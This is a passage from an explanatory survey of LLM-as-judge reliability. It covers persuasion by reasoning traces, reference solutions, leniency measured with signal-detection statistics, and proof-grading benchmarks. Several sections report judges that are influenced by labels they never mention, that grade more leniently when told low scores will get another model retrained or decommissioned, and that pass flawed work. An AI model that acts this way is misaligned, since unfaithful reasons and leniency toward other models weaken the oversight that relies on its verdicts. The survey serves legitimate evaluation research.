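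Some of Claude's extra rejections may be defensible. The prompt reserved "certain" for cases where the judge was sure, and many traces contain doubts. In one trace about when Toyota first came to the United States, Qwen3-8B mentions that some sources might say 1957, the correct year, but settles on 1958. A judge has some reason to be unsure when a trace wavers like this before reaching a right answer. Claude may also have found real mistakes in traces that ended in right answers. Failing such a trace is an error only if the judge is grading the answer rather than the steps. The study recorded only whether each answer was right, so its data can't separate these cases.

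The clearest evidence of persuasion comes from the reasoning traces that DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote. On Natural Questions, Claude accepted only about 12% of DeepSeek's wrong answers without the traces, but 63% with them. GPT-4o's rate rose from 17% to 87%. Both judges could reject most of the wrong answers, but accepted most of them after reading an argument for them. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's traces are well structured and highly plausible even when they lead to a wrong answer.

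The Claude figures need some caution. Without a trace, Claude failed 9% of Qwen3-8B's right answers but 64% of Qwen3-14B's, although both models were giving short answers to questions from the same set. The answers alone seem unlikely to explain such a large difference. Claude's verdicts also changed little when it saw traces from Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, so its apparent gain comes from one set of traces. The result for Qwen3-8B as a judge is more reliable, because its false-pass rate rose by more than 30 percentage points whichever model wrote the traces.

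#### Maths

Traces give the judge more legitimate help on maths, because they contain the calculation and a judge limited to one word has no room to do its own. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the share of Qwen3-8B's verdicts that were correct rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it saw the traces. However, 94% of the 500 answers were right, and the judge passed 99% of all answers when it saw the traces. It passed 12 of the 30 wrong answers without the traces and 26 with them.

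The researchers also made a balanced set from harder competition problems, with 70 right answers and 70 wrong ones. Qwen3-8B passed 37 of the wrong answers without the trace and 59 with it. With the trace, Claude passed 38 wrong answers instead of 49, but it also failed 15 right answers instead of 2. GPT-4o passed only one wrong answer without the trace and six with it. Of the six judges tested on this set, only Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate overall with the trace, and its accuracy without it was barely above chance.

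### Fluency and factual errors

To find out which features of a trace affect the verdict, Tu and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to Qwen3-8B's traces on Natural Questions, leaving the question and answer unchanged. One version contained four true statements, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days and that adults typically have 206 bones. In other versions, some or all of the statements were false, such as that the Earth's orbit takes 100 days. The researchers describe the true statements as a test of fluency, because they interrupt the argument without adding an error, and the false ones as a test of factuality.

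The table shows the share of answers that each judge passed when the sentences came at the start of the trace. In this experiment, 44.8% of the answers were right.

| Judge | Original trace | Four true statements | One of the four false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 58.8% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 13.4% | 23.4% |
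| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

For Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o, the interruption caused a drop of about 30 points, and making one of the statements false added only 2 to 5 points to that drop. GPT-4o passed more answers when all the statements were false than when all were true. A judge that was mainly checking facts should react little to true statements and strongly to false ones.

The position of the true statements also mattered. When they came at the end of the trace instead of the start, Qwen3-8B passed 86.0% and GPT-4o passed 39.2%. The researchers compare this to a human reader who loses trust in a whole argument after an early mistake.

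A lower pass rate doesn't mean better judging. DeepSeek-V3.1 passed at most 1% of answers when the statements came at the start, so it must have rejected nearly all of the right ones. The study doesn't give separate pass rates for right and wrong answers here, so we can't tell whether any judge got better at distinguishing them. The manipulation also doesn't isolate fluency. A paragraph about bones and oceans in an answer about a pop song is a sign that something went wrong with the model that wrote it, and a cautious reader might reasonably trust the answer less. A cleaner test of fluency would keep every step of the reasoning and only make the prose clumsier.

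All of these judges also had to give their verdict immediately and write nothing else, which left them very little room to check several steps of reasoning. These results may therefore understate what the same models can do when allowed to reason first.

### Questions the judge can't answer

Even with time to reason, a judge can check a step only if it knows enough to tell whether the step is right. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when it doesn't. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked solutions, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a 2023 question set. Six models answered all 200. Experts then marked the 1,200 responses and failed any that contained an error anywhere.

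In one question, a company leases telephones for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 in each of the next two springs. The task is to show the effect on its 2023 accounts. The accounting standard allows a simpler treatment for low-value items, so the expected answer spreads the $21,000 evenly over 24 months and records nine months of it, $7,875. A judge that doesn't apply this exception could easily mark a careful calculation under the ordinary lease rules as correct.

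Five of the six models also served as judges and could reason before giving a verdict. The experts had marked these models' own answers, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. Each judge graded with no reference solution, with its own answer as the reference, or with a solution written by a person. The figures below are Cohen's kappa between the judge and the experts when the judge marked one response at a time.

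| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Answered correctly: human reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Answered wrongly: own answer as reference | Answered wrongly: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
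| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

On questions they had answered wrongly, the judges did barely better than chance without a reference, but a correct reference brought most of them to reasonably good agreement. The gap between questions a judge could and couldn't answer is harder to interpret, because kappa depends on the base rate and the two groups probably contain different shares of correct responses. The comparison between references doesn't have this problem, because the judge marks the same responses each time, so GPT-4o's rise in kappa from 0.16 to 0.81 comes from the reference.

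Using the judge's own answer as the reference made its grading worse on questions it had got wrong. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct response from a pair on such questions, kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16, presumably because the judge favoured responses that agreed with its mistake. A 2023 study found that GPT-4 accepted fewer wrong answers on ten maths questions after generating its own reference, but that method helps only when the reference is right. Krumdick and colleagues checked the references GPT-4 had written for the 40 maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

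#### What a reference solution changes

A judge with a reference can compare answers instead of solving the problem. It can see that a response's figure differs from the $7,875 in the reference without working out the rule for low-value leases. Comparing is much easier, which explains why Qwen 2.5 7B could do better with a human reference than the much larger GPT-4o without one. An older study, *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), likewise found that models with a reference could grade accurately even on questions they had first answered wrongly.

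A judge that is given a reference solution also repeats its mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues had people edit the human solutions to reach wrong answers in the same style. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, overall agreement across the five judges was 0.69 when they were given the human solution, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the edited one. It was 0.61 with solutions that GPT-4o had written and people had verified. The correctness of the reference therefore matters most, and a person can check a model's solution instead of writing one.

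The judges didn't follow the wrong references completely. When a judge passed a response that contradicted the wrong reference, it had sometimes spotted the mistake and overruled the reference, but more often it had misread one of the two texts and declared that they agreed. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) gave judges the correct answer and asked them to label responses correct, incomplete or incorrect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 68.7% agreement with the human labels on 330 responses under the stricter count, and 83.9% when "correct" and "incomplete" counted as the same label. Many of the disagreements were therefore probably about how much detail an answer needed, which a reference alone doesn't settle.

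A reference can even make a judge worse when a task has many good answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), judges looked for errors in news summaries. Access to the original article made their complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The judges may have treated differences from the reference as errors. On questions with a single right answer, a reference helped. Proofs fall between these cases, since a theorem is either proved or not but can have many proofs. A judge with one reference proof could wrongly penalise a sound proof that uses a different method.

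To catch some errors, a judge needs the material a response relied on, rather than a solution or more skill. In one example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked an assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't say. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three separate runs. When given the passages, the same judge identified one that gives a price per square foot. Better reasoning could not have revealed this from the reply alone. The same applies to a trace that cites a document, a tool's output or an earlier conversation that the judge can't see.

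Judges tend to grade leniently when they have nothing to compare a response with. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) examined 12 judges that rated single responses without a reference, and found that their scores clustered near the top of the scale because most responses seem strong in isolation.

#### Whether checking requires the ability to solve

A judge could in principle check a trace even on a problem it can't solve, as long as every step depends only on the text and on rules the judge knows. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A good proof is also easier to check than to find, because it breaks a hard problem into small steps that a reader can confirm one at a time.

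On the finance questions, however, a trace can apply the wrong accounting rule and still get all the later arithmetic right, so only someone who knows the right rule will catch the error. Natural Questions is similar because its traces are mostly claims recalled from memory, which the judge can check only against its own memory.

Tu and colleagues are more pessimistic about traces in general. They argue that evaluating a trace usually takes more ability than judging an answer, because the judge has to verify many steps and notice subtle errors, so a model that struggles to judge answers is unlikely to grade reasoning well. This seems right for long traces, where one missed error is enough to make the verdict wrong, but less so for proofs written in small, explicit steps. Neither study settles the question, since both mainly measure whether judges recognise correct responses, not whether they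 can find a faulty step in a problem they can't solve.

The judges in *No Free Labels* are also old, and the best of them, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. Current models can answer many more questions, so they will less often have to grade answers to questions they can't solve. But people also use them to grade harder work, including work by equally strong models. The link between solving and judging matters for self-preference too, since a judge that gets a question wrong may repeat its own mistake when it grades.

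### Reasoning before the verdict

If judges get persuaded because they answer too quickly, reasoning first should help. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* by running each of three small Qwen3 models with and without a reasoning phase. The judges had to pick the better of two responses on a benchmark where the better one is known, and they saw each pair in both orders. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

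For the largest of the three models, with 4 billion parameters, the reasoning phase raised accuracy from 77.1% to 96.1% on maths and coding problems and from 60.1% to 78.8% on chat comparisons designed to be difficult. On ordinary chat, where the model already scored 95.1%, it added one point. Replacing the reasoning phase with a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 85.7% on the maths and coding problems, about half the gain from reasoning. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt gave 79.2% and used almost nine times as much computation as the plain prompt, while reasoning used about two and a half times as much. The one exception was safety, where a marking scheme without reasoning scored 95.3% and reasoning scored 87.7%.

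Deliberation raised the score of the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, from 51.5% to 70.3% on the reasoning problems. The model stayed below 50% on difficult chat and safety, where deliberation didn't make up for its lack of ability.

Jayarao and colleagues also measured how often the 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict when something irrelevant changed. When told that 90% of people preferred one of the responses, the judge kept 86.6% of its verdicts without reasoning and 91.8% with reasoning. When the worse response was padded with extra words, it kept 73.9% without reasoning and 83.5% with reasoning. Reasoning made the verdicts more stable, but padding still changed about one in six of the verdicts reached with reasoning.

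More reasoning doesn't always help. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on language teaching, compared three judge prompts using Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. Judges agreed with human raters less when they were given a reference and asked to reason step by step than when they were given a reference without that request, or a plain prompt. A possible explanation is that a judge with a reference has little left to work out, and a longer reply gives it more chances to reach an unfounded objection. The comparison covers only 48 tasks, and language teaching is very different from maths. On *Hard2Verify*, described above, asking for a verdict on every step helped strong judges and hurt a weaker one.

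These experiments measure accuracy, but they don't establish that the reasons a judge writes down determined its verdict. The question of faithfulness therefore applies to the judge's own trace too.

### Influences that judges don't mention

Researchers test this with hints, as they do for other traces. For judges, the hint is usually a label that contains no information about the response's content.

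In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short creative texts. After each pair they added labels, for example that the first response dated from 2025 and the second from 1950, and then swapped the labels. The texts stayed the same, so any consistent change in the choice came from the labels. The table shows how many percentage points more often the judge chose the first response when it carried the favoured label, and how often the judge's written reason mentioned the label.

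| Judge | Label | Texts | Shift in choices | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 or 1950 | Factual | 30 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 or 1950 | Factual | 32 points | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2025 or 1950 | Creative | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | Creative | 74 points | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black or white author | Factual | 3 points | 46% |

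The dates influenced the choices of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, but neither judge ever mentioned them. Qwen3-235B often mentioned the author's ethnicity but hardly changed its choices. A judge's written reason can therefore omit something that influenced its verdict or cite something that had little effect. Gender labels had no consistent effect on any judge. Averaged over all labels and judges, the labels shifted choices more for creative texts than for factual answers (about 23 points against 18), although the judges mentioned them less often (2% against 10%).

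Some of the shifts are defensible, even though the researchers call the labels irrelevant. A scientific explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, and an expert's answer is more likely to be right, so a judge that can't reliably tell which of two answers is correct could sensibly give such a label some weight. Doing so is harder to justify for creative writing, where the shifts were larger. Even when using the label is sensible, the judge's explanation should mention it, because otherwise readers will think the verdict rests on the text alone.

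The reply format limits what can be concluded from the study. Judges had to state their choice before giving a reason, so the reason, which was brief, could not have affected the choice. A judge that reasons before its verdict might reveal more of what influenced it.

#### Telling the judge what its verdict will cause

One experiment suggests that reasoning first isn't enough. In *Context Over Content* (2026), Gupta, Nair and colleagues had three judges grade 1,520 responses from safety and quality benchmarks, for a total of 18,240 judgments. Sometimes they added a sentence to the judge's instructions about what would happen to the model that wrote the response. In one version, low scores would lead to the model being retrained, and in another to it being decommissioned. The responses were the same in every version.

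The judges became more lenient when the instructions mentioned these consequences. With the warning about retraining, the share of responses that DeepSeek-R1 flagged as unsafe fell by up to 7.1 percentage points, or about a fifth of its original rate. For Qwen2.5-72B the corresponding drop was 6.0 points. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before it answers, but it never acknowledged the added sentence in that reasoning, so reading the reasoning would not have revealed the sentence's effect.

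Gupta and colleagues also tried a sentence about deployment, which they expected to make the judges stricter. It made them more lenient too, and produced the largest drop in the study, from 33.1% to 23.3% of one group of responses for DeepSeek-R1. This makes it less likely that the judges were protecting the other model. The researchers suggest that any mention of consequences might trigger a tendency to avoid conflict, or that training models to be helpful makes them lenient when the stakes seem high. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

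These figures are among the largest shifts, so typical ones were smaller. The judges were also grading whole responses for safety and quality, whereas a judge checking a proof has firmer criteria. Still, leaving the purpose of the scores out of a judge's instructions is an easy precaution.

#### Writing the evidence down first

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to make a judge's verdict depend more on its reasons. Their five judges were small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the tests, the judges compared two summaries of the same document that one model had written with the same content in different words, so the best verdict was a tie. The researchers labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as produced by an older extractive program, which copies sentences from the document. They asked for a verdict with the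 labels swapped, then revealed the true labels and asked again.

When the judges gave a verdict straight away, the reveal changed it in 76% to 85% of cases. Asking them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding made almost no difference (76% to 82%). The rate fell to between 5% and 22% under a stricter procedure, in which the judge first wrote notes on each criterion with supporting quotations from the texts. It then scored the summaries using only those notes, which it could no longer edit, and the scores determined the verdict.

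Part of the improvement may come from ties. Judges that used fixed notes called 82% to 94% of unlabelled pairs a tie, and a judge that nearly always answers "tie" has few verdicts to change. But judges that only considered the criteria also called most unlabelled pairs a tie (71% to 84%), and revealing the labels still changed most of their verdicts. So the fixed notes probably helped apart from any effect of ties.

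Misleading labels also changed how some judges explained their verdicts, even when the verdicts were the same as those given without labels. The explanation leaned towards the label in about 43% of these cases for Mistral 7B, and in 10% or less for Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Zephyr 7B. Tapwal and colleagues measured this with software that compares the meaning of texts, not with human readers, and they report no confidence intervals.

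The study didn't include grading proofs, but its procedure is easy to apply to them. Before giving a verdict, a judge could quote each step it flags as doubtful and state what would have to be true for the step to hold. A person can then check the quoted step without trusting the judge's explanation of how it reached its verdict.

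## Leniency: passing work that experts fail

In *QEDBench*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had seven language-model judges grade university-level proofs. In runs where the judges could write a critique, they often described a serious mathematical flaw but still gave a pass or an overly generous score. One problem asked for a function that belongs to the space $L^p$ for a given $p$ and to no other $L^q$ (a function is in $L^p$ if the $p$-th power of its absolute value has a finite integral). GPT-5.2 Pro correctly noted that the proposed function belongs to $L^q$ for every $q$ below $p$, and so fails the main requirement, but it gave the proof half marks.

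### What leniency can mean

Judges can give more credit than experts because of three different faults, all of which are called leniency:

- Constant shift: the judge adds about the same amount to every score.
- Low threshold: the judge ranks work much as experts do, but sets its pass mark too low.
- Poor discrimination: the judge often can't tell flawed work from sound work.

Suppose experts grade six proofs out of 7 and pass those with at least 6 points. Two judges grade the same proofs.

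| | Proof 1 | Proof 2 | Proof 3 | Proof 4 | Proof 5 | Proof 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Judge A | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Judge B | 6 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Judge A adds two points to every score, up to the maximum, and so passes proof 4. Raising its pass mark to 7 makes its verdicts match the experts'. Raising the pass mark also works for a judge whose scores match the experts' but whose pass mark is 4, and someone who saw only passes and fails couldn't tell that judge from judge A. Judge B passes proofs 1 and 3. With a pass mark of 7, it would still pass proof 3 and would also fail proof 6, the best of the set. Judge B ranks the proofs in the wrong order, so no pass mark gives the right verdicts.

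Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates the threshold from the ability to discriminate. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses its standard formulas to study when models should act, and they apply equally to judges:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

Here $H$ is the share of sound traces that the judge passes and $F$ is its false-pass rate. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. The sensitivity $d'$ is 0 for a judge that passes sound and flawed work equally often, and it grows as the judge gets better at telling them apart. The criterion $c$ is the threshold, which is 0 when the two error rates are equal and negative when the judge is lenient.

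The example judge from the first section, which passes 98% of sound traces and 40% of flawed ones, has a $d'$ of 2.3 and a $c$ of −0.9. If a stricter threshold moved $c$ to 0, both error rates would be about 12%. For a judge with a $d'$ of 1, the same change would leave both error rates at 31%, and any further cut in false passes would cause more false fails. These estimates are rough because the formulas assume that the evidence for sound and for flawed work follows two bell curves with the same spread.

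A judge's instructions can change its threshold for passing work. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four judges changed between 32.0% and 70.5% of their verdicts on one set of items when their instructions became more lenient, and at least 99% of the changes were from "unsafe" to "safe". The judge's context can also change the threshold. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) found that LLM verifiers became more lenient when their context included prior audit-repair material.

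### University proofs graded by experts and judges

QEDBench has 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses, in ten fields, including analysis and graph theory. Five models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote more than 1,300 proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues recruited 48 experts with at least some doctoral-level coursework, who spent over 1,000 hours grading proofs in their own fields. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

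The scale was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, with a pass mark of 0.9. A proof with one small oversight, such as a missing minor edge case, got 0.9 and passed, while a proof with one small but genuine error got 0.75 and failed. The judges used the same scale. They received the proof and a marking scheme that GPT-5.2 Pro had drafted and the experts had revised, and had to give a score before writing any justification.

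The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table shows three of the judges. Gonzalez and colleagues report the pass rates and false-pass rates in their text, and the false-fail rates for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama follow from those figures.

| Judge | Pass rate | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 8.7% | 1.7 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 1.4 | −0.4 |
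| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2.5% | 1.3 | −1.3 |

GPT-5.2 Pro had the lowest false-pass rate of the seven judges and Llama 4 Maverick the highest.

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', but only because its two kinds of error largely cancelled out. Among 1,000 proofs, 677 would be sound and 323 flawed. DeepSeek-V3 would pass 128 of the flawed proofs and fail 83 of the sound ones, so it would pass only 45 more proofs than the experts. More than one in six of the proofs it passed would be flawed. GPT-5.2 Pro would make fewer mistakes overall (182 against 211), but its pass rate was further from the experts' because fewer of its false passes were offset by false fails.

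Judging by the last two columns, Llama's extreme leniency seems to come mostly from its threshold, since its sensitivity is only slightly below DeepSeek-V3's. With DeepSeek-V3's threshold, it would pass about 42% of flawed proofs instead of 75%, and fail about 14% of sound ones. But a stricter threshold alone would not make any of these judges reliable. To pass only 10% of flawed proofs, GPT-5.2 Pro would have to fail about 35% of sound ones.

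#### How serious the missed errors were

Some false passes come from small differences in score. A judge that gives 0.9 to a proof the experts gave 0.75 has passed a flawed proof, although the scores differ by only 0.15. On average, GPT-5.2 Pro scored proofs 0.035 higher than the experts did (0.830 against 0.795), while Llama scored them 0.106 higher. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that the expert grades may undercount valid but unusual proofs, so some of the judges' passes may have been correct.

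Other false passes went to proofs that were clearly wrong. One algebra problem asked for a proof of a false statement. Some submitted proofs relied on the invented fact that every ideal of polynomials in two variables consists of the multiples of a single polynomial. (An ideal is a collection closed under addition and under multiplication by any polynomial. The polynomials with no constant term form an ideal, but they aren't all multiples of any single member.) The experts gave these proofs 0, and nearly every judge gave them 0.9.

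Judges also gave partial credit to submissions that contained no solution. When a model timed out, its submission sometimes contained only the problem and an error message. GPT-5.2 Pro repeatedly gave such submissions 0.25 or 0.5, and in one case the stated reason was that the submission included the problem and its formatting. This partial credit raises average scores but not pass rates, so the two measures of leniency can differ for the same judge.

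The grading scale doesn't seem to cause the leniency. When Gonzalez and colleagues asked for a pass or fail instead, the most lenient judges still accepted many proofs that the experts rejected. Persuasive presentation may have contributed, since the scores that Llama and Qwen 2.5 Max gave rose slightly with the density of mathematical notation, though GPT-5.2 Pro's did not.

### Where judges are harsher than experts

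Judges can also give less credit than human experts do, and in QEDBench the direction of the gap depended on the field. In combinatorics, which often requires constructing a new object, Llama's average score was 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's average was 0.14 below the experts' and Grok 4's was 0.15 below. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 were also slightly harsher than the experts on algorithms, by 0.05 and 0.07. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept routine steps in a standard complex-analysis calculation, while judges give less credit when those steps aren't written out.

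Part of this pattern would appear even if a judge's error rates were the same in every field. A judge can be too generous only with flawed proofs and too harsh only with sound ones, so the share of flawed proofs in a field affects which error the judge makes more often. At DeepSeek-V3's overall error rates, its pass rate would exceed the experts' in fields where they passed fewer than about 76% of proofs, and fall below theirs where they passed more. Many combinatorics proofs were flawed. For example, experts passed only 27.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs in combinatorics, but all of its proofs on differential equations.

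Base rates probably can't explain the complex-analysis result, though. If DeepSeek-V3 failed 12.3% of sound proofs and gave each a 0, its average score would drop by only about 0.12, and it usually gives failing proofs some credit. So it seems to have been unusually strict in complex analysis. But the sample is small. A separate check of 214 of the benchmark's problems included only six from complex analysis.

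DeepSeek-V3 graded one solution harshly because it followed the question too literally. The problem asked for a proof that two conditions were together equivalent to a network having only one minimum spanning tree (the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point). One of the conditions isn't necessary, and the solution gave a counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 judged the counterexample valid but gave the solution 0.75, a fail, because the question had asked for a proof.

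In other tasks, judges reject correct answers for lack of detail. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions that had official answers. The judge wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers and wrongly passed 0.9%. The raters considered 72% of the answers correct, so the judge failed 15% of the correct answers and passed about 3% of the incorrect ones. The answers it wrongly failed typically agreed with the official answer but were less specific.

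A long trace could also make a judge harsher. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) sets out two hypotheses about traces that look rigorous. They could make errors harder to detect, which would lower the judge's sensitivity. Or their extra claims could give the judge more to doubt, which would shift its threshold towards rejection and lead it to fail more correct work. The paper predicts that labelling each piece of evidence with the option it describes would reduce these false rejections, because part of the doubt would come from claims the judge can't check.

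### The effect of a stricter marking scheme

A stricter marking scheme had only a small effect on leniency in QEDBench, though it should have reduced leniency if vague instructions were the cause. The judges graded every proof a second time with a scheme for a specific course, which penalised advanced theorems that the student hadn't derived.

| Judge | False-pass rate, original scheme | False-pass rate, stricter scheme | False-fail rate, original scheme | False-fail rate, stricter scheme |
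|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | 34.4% | 8.7% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 35.1% | 12.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | 72.1% | 2.5% | 3.4% |

All three judges passed fewer flawed proofs and failed more sound ones, as they would if only the threshold had moved. Their sensitivity fell slightly in each case. The correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's scores and the experts' dropped from 0.69 to 0.67.

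The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one Gonzalez and colleagues draw, which is that a judge's own standard for a good proof largely overrides its instructions. The experts graded only with the original scheme, so a judge that correctly penalised the use of an advanced theorem under the stricter scheme could be counted as making an error. The stricter scheme also restricted which methods a proof could use but didn't help the judge find invalid steps, so there was little reason to expect the judge to distinguish good proofs from bad ones any better. The safety judges described above responded much more strongly to their instructions, perhaps because those instructions changed where to draw the line on content the judges could already recognise.

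### Missed errors in mostly valid work

When nearly all the work is sound, a judge can have high overall accuracy yet catch very few errors. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had fourteen models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and judge one another's feedback. Human experts labelled every item of feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid. Invalid feedback either gave wrong advice or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

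Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid items but under 25% of the invalid ones, a false-pass rate above 75%. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. Only 453 of the 5,973 labelled items (about 7.6%) were invalid, so the bias has little effect on overall accuracy. A judge that recognised exactly 96% of valid items and 25% of invalid ones would be right on about 91% of all items, slightly below the 92% it would get by passing everything.

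Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the largest share of invalid items (53.5%) but the smallest share of valid ones (83.8%). Its $d'$ is about 1.1, the same as for a judge that recognises 96% of valid items and 25% of invalid ones. It therefore seems to have been stricter than such a judge but no better at telling good feedback from bad.

The 14 judges are models from 2025 or earlier, and the study covers one task. Feedback can be partly right, for example when it finds the bug but suggests a fix that doesn't work, so it may be harder to pass or fail than a finished proof. Jain and colleagues also propose a voting rule and a statistical correction for the bias.

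### An early failure on olympiad proofs

An early test on hard proofs gave even worse results. In *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), former national-level competitors graded proofs by 11 models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, worth 42 points in total. Each model tried every problem four times. Three model judges then graded the same proofs using a marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded proof.

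| Model that wrote the proofs | Experts | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 13.8 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 19.0 | 18.4 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |

The largest inflation was nearly 22-fold, from 0.9 to 19.5. The judges often awarded points for incorrect or unjustified reasoning.

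o3-mini's totals were higher than the experts' and only weakly correlated with them, so subtracting a constant would not have fixed its scores. Across all 11 models, its totals averaged 18.7 and the experts' averaged 4.6, with a correlation of about 0.18. It gave its highest total to QwQ, whose proofs were among the worst. Petrov and colleagues suggest that QwQ's attempts were simpler and so easier for a judge to follow, while some other models presented several solutions at once. When o4-mini graded the proofs, the correlation was about 0.65, and its totals were much closer to the experts' for most models, though not for the proofs by o1-pro or o3-mini.

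All of these judges had a correct solution and a marking scheme, but these weren't enough to make a weak judge accurate. The models are also old, and o4-mini was much more accurate than o3-mini although they came out only months apart.

### Why averages can agree when single verdicts don't

Later in 2025, Luong and colleagues reported far better agreement on proofs of similar difficulty. Their judge, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a reference solution and grading guidelines, and its average grades for 14 models had the correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 with the experts' described above. But when models graded single proofs without this material, they chose the right one of four categories only 44.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 54.0% (o3) of the time. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time, since the set was roughly balanced.

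Part of the difference comes from the missing reference and guidelines. The other part comes from averaging, which cancels errors in single grades. Each of the 14 averages covered 30 problems. Suppose the judge's errors on single proofs are independent and have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points. If the models' true averages have a standard deviation of $\tau$ and each average covers $n$ proofs, the correlation between the judge's averages and the true ones is about

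$$r = \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}}$$

On the basic problems, the experts' averages ranged from 11.9% to 89.0% of the available points, which gives a $\tau$ of about 1.6 points out of 7. With $n = 30$, a correlation of 0.96 is compatible with a $\sigma$ of about 2.6 points. A judge could therefore often give a 4 to a proof that deserves a 1 or a 7 and still rank the models almost perfectly.

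This is an illustration rather than an estimate of the judge's real error, because errors on real proofs aren't independent. Correlation also ignores any constant shift, so it wouldn't change if every average rose by two points, or if an error affected every model's proof of one problem equally.

The spread of the models' scores also affects the correlation. It's much harder to rank several models that score between 50% and 55% than two that score 12% and 89%. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, on 170 internal systems that Google developed while preparing for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Many of these were probably variants with similar scores, which may explain some of the drop.

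A judge's average score can almost exactly match people's even when the judge grades some kinds of work better than others. In *BenGER* (2026), a judge graded solutions to German legal problems, and its average differed from the reviewers' by only 0.01 raw points. Its scores for whether the legal result was correct had a correlation with the human grades of 0.76 for solutions written by people, but 0.62 for solutions written by models. The reviewers' highest and lowest scores for a solution differed by 23.9 points on average, so an exact match with any one reviewer isn't a reasonable target.

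### Reference solutions and marking schemes

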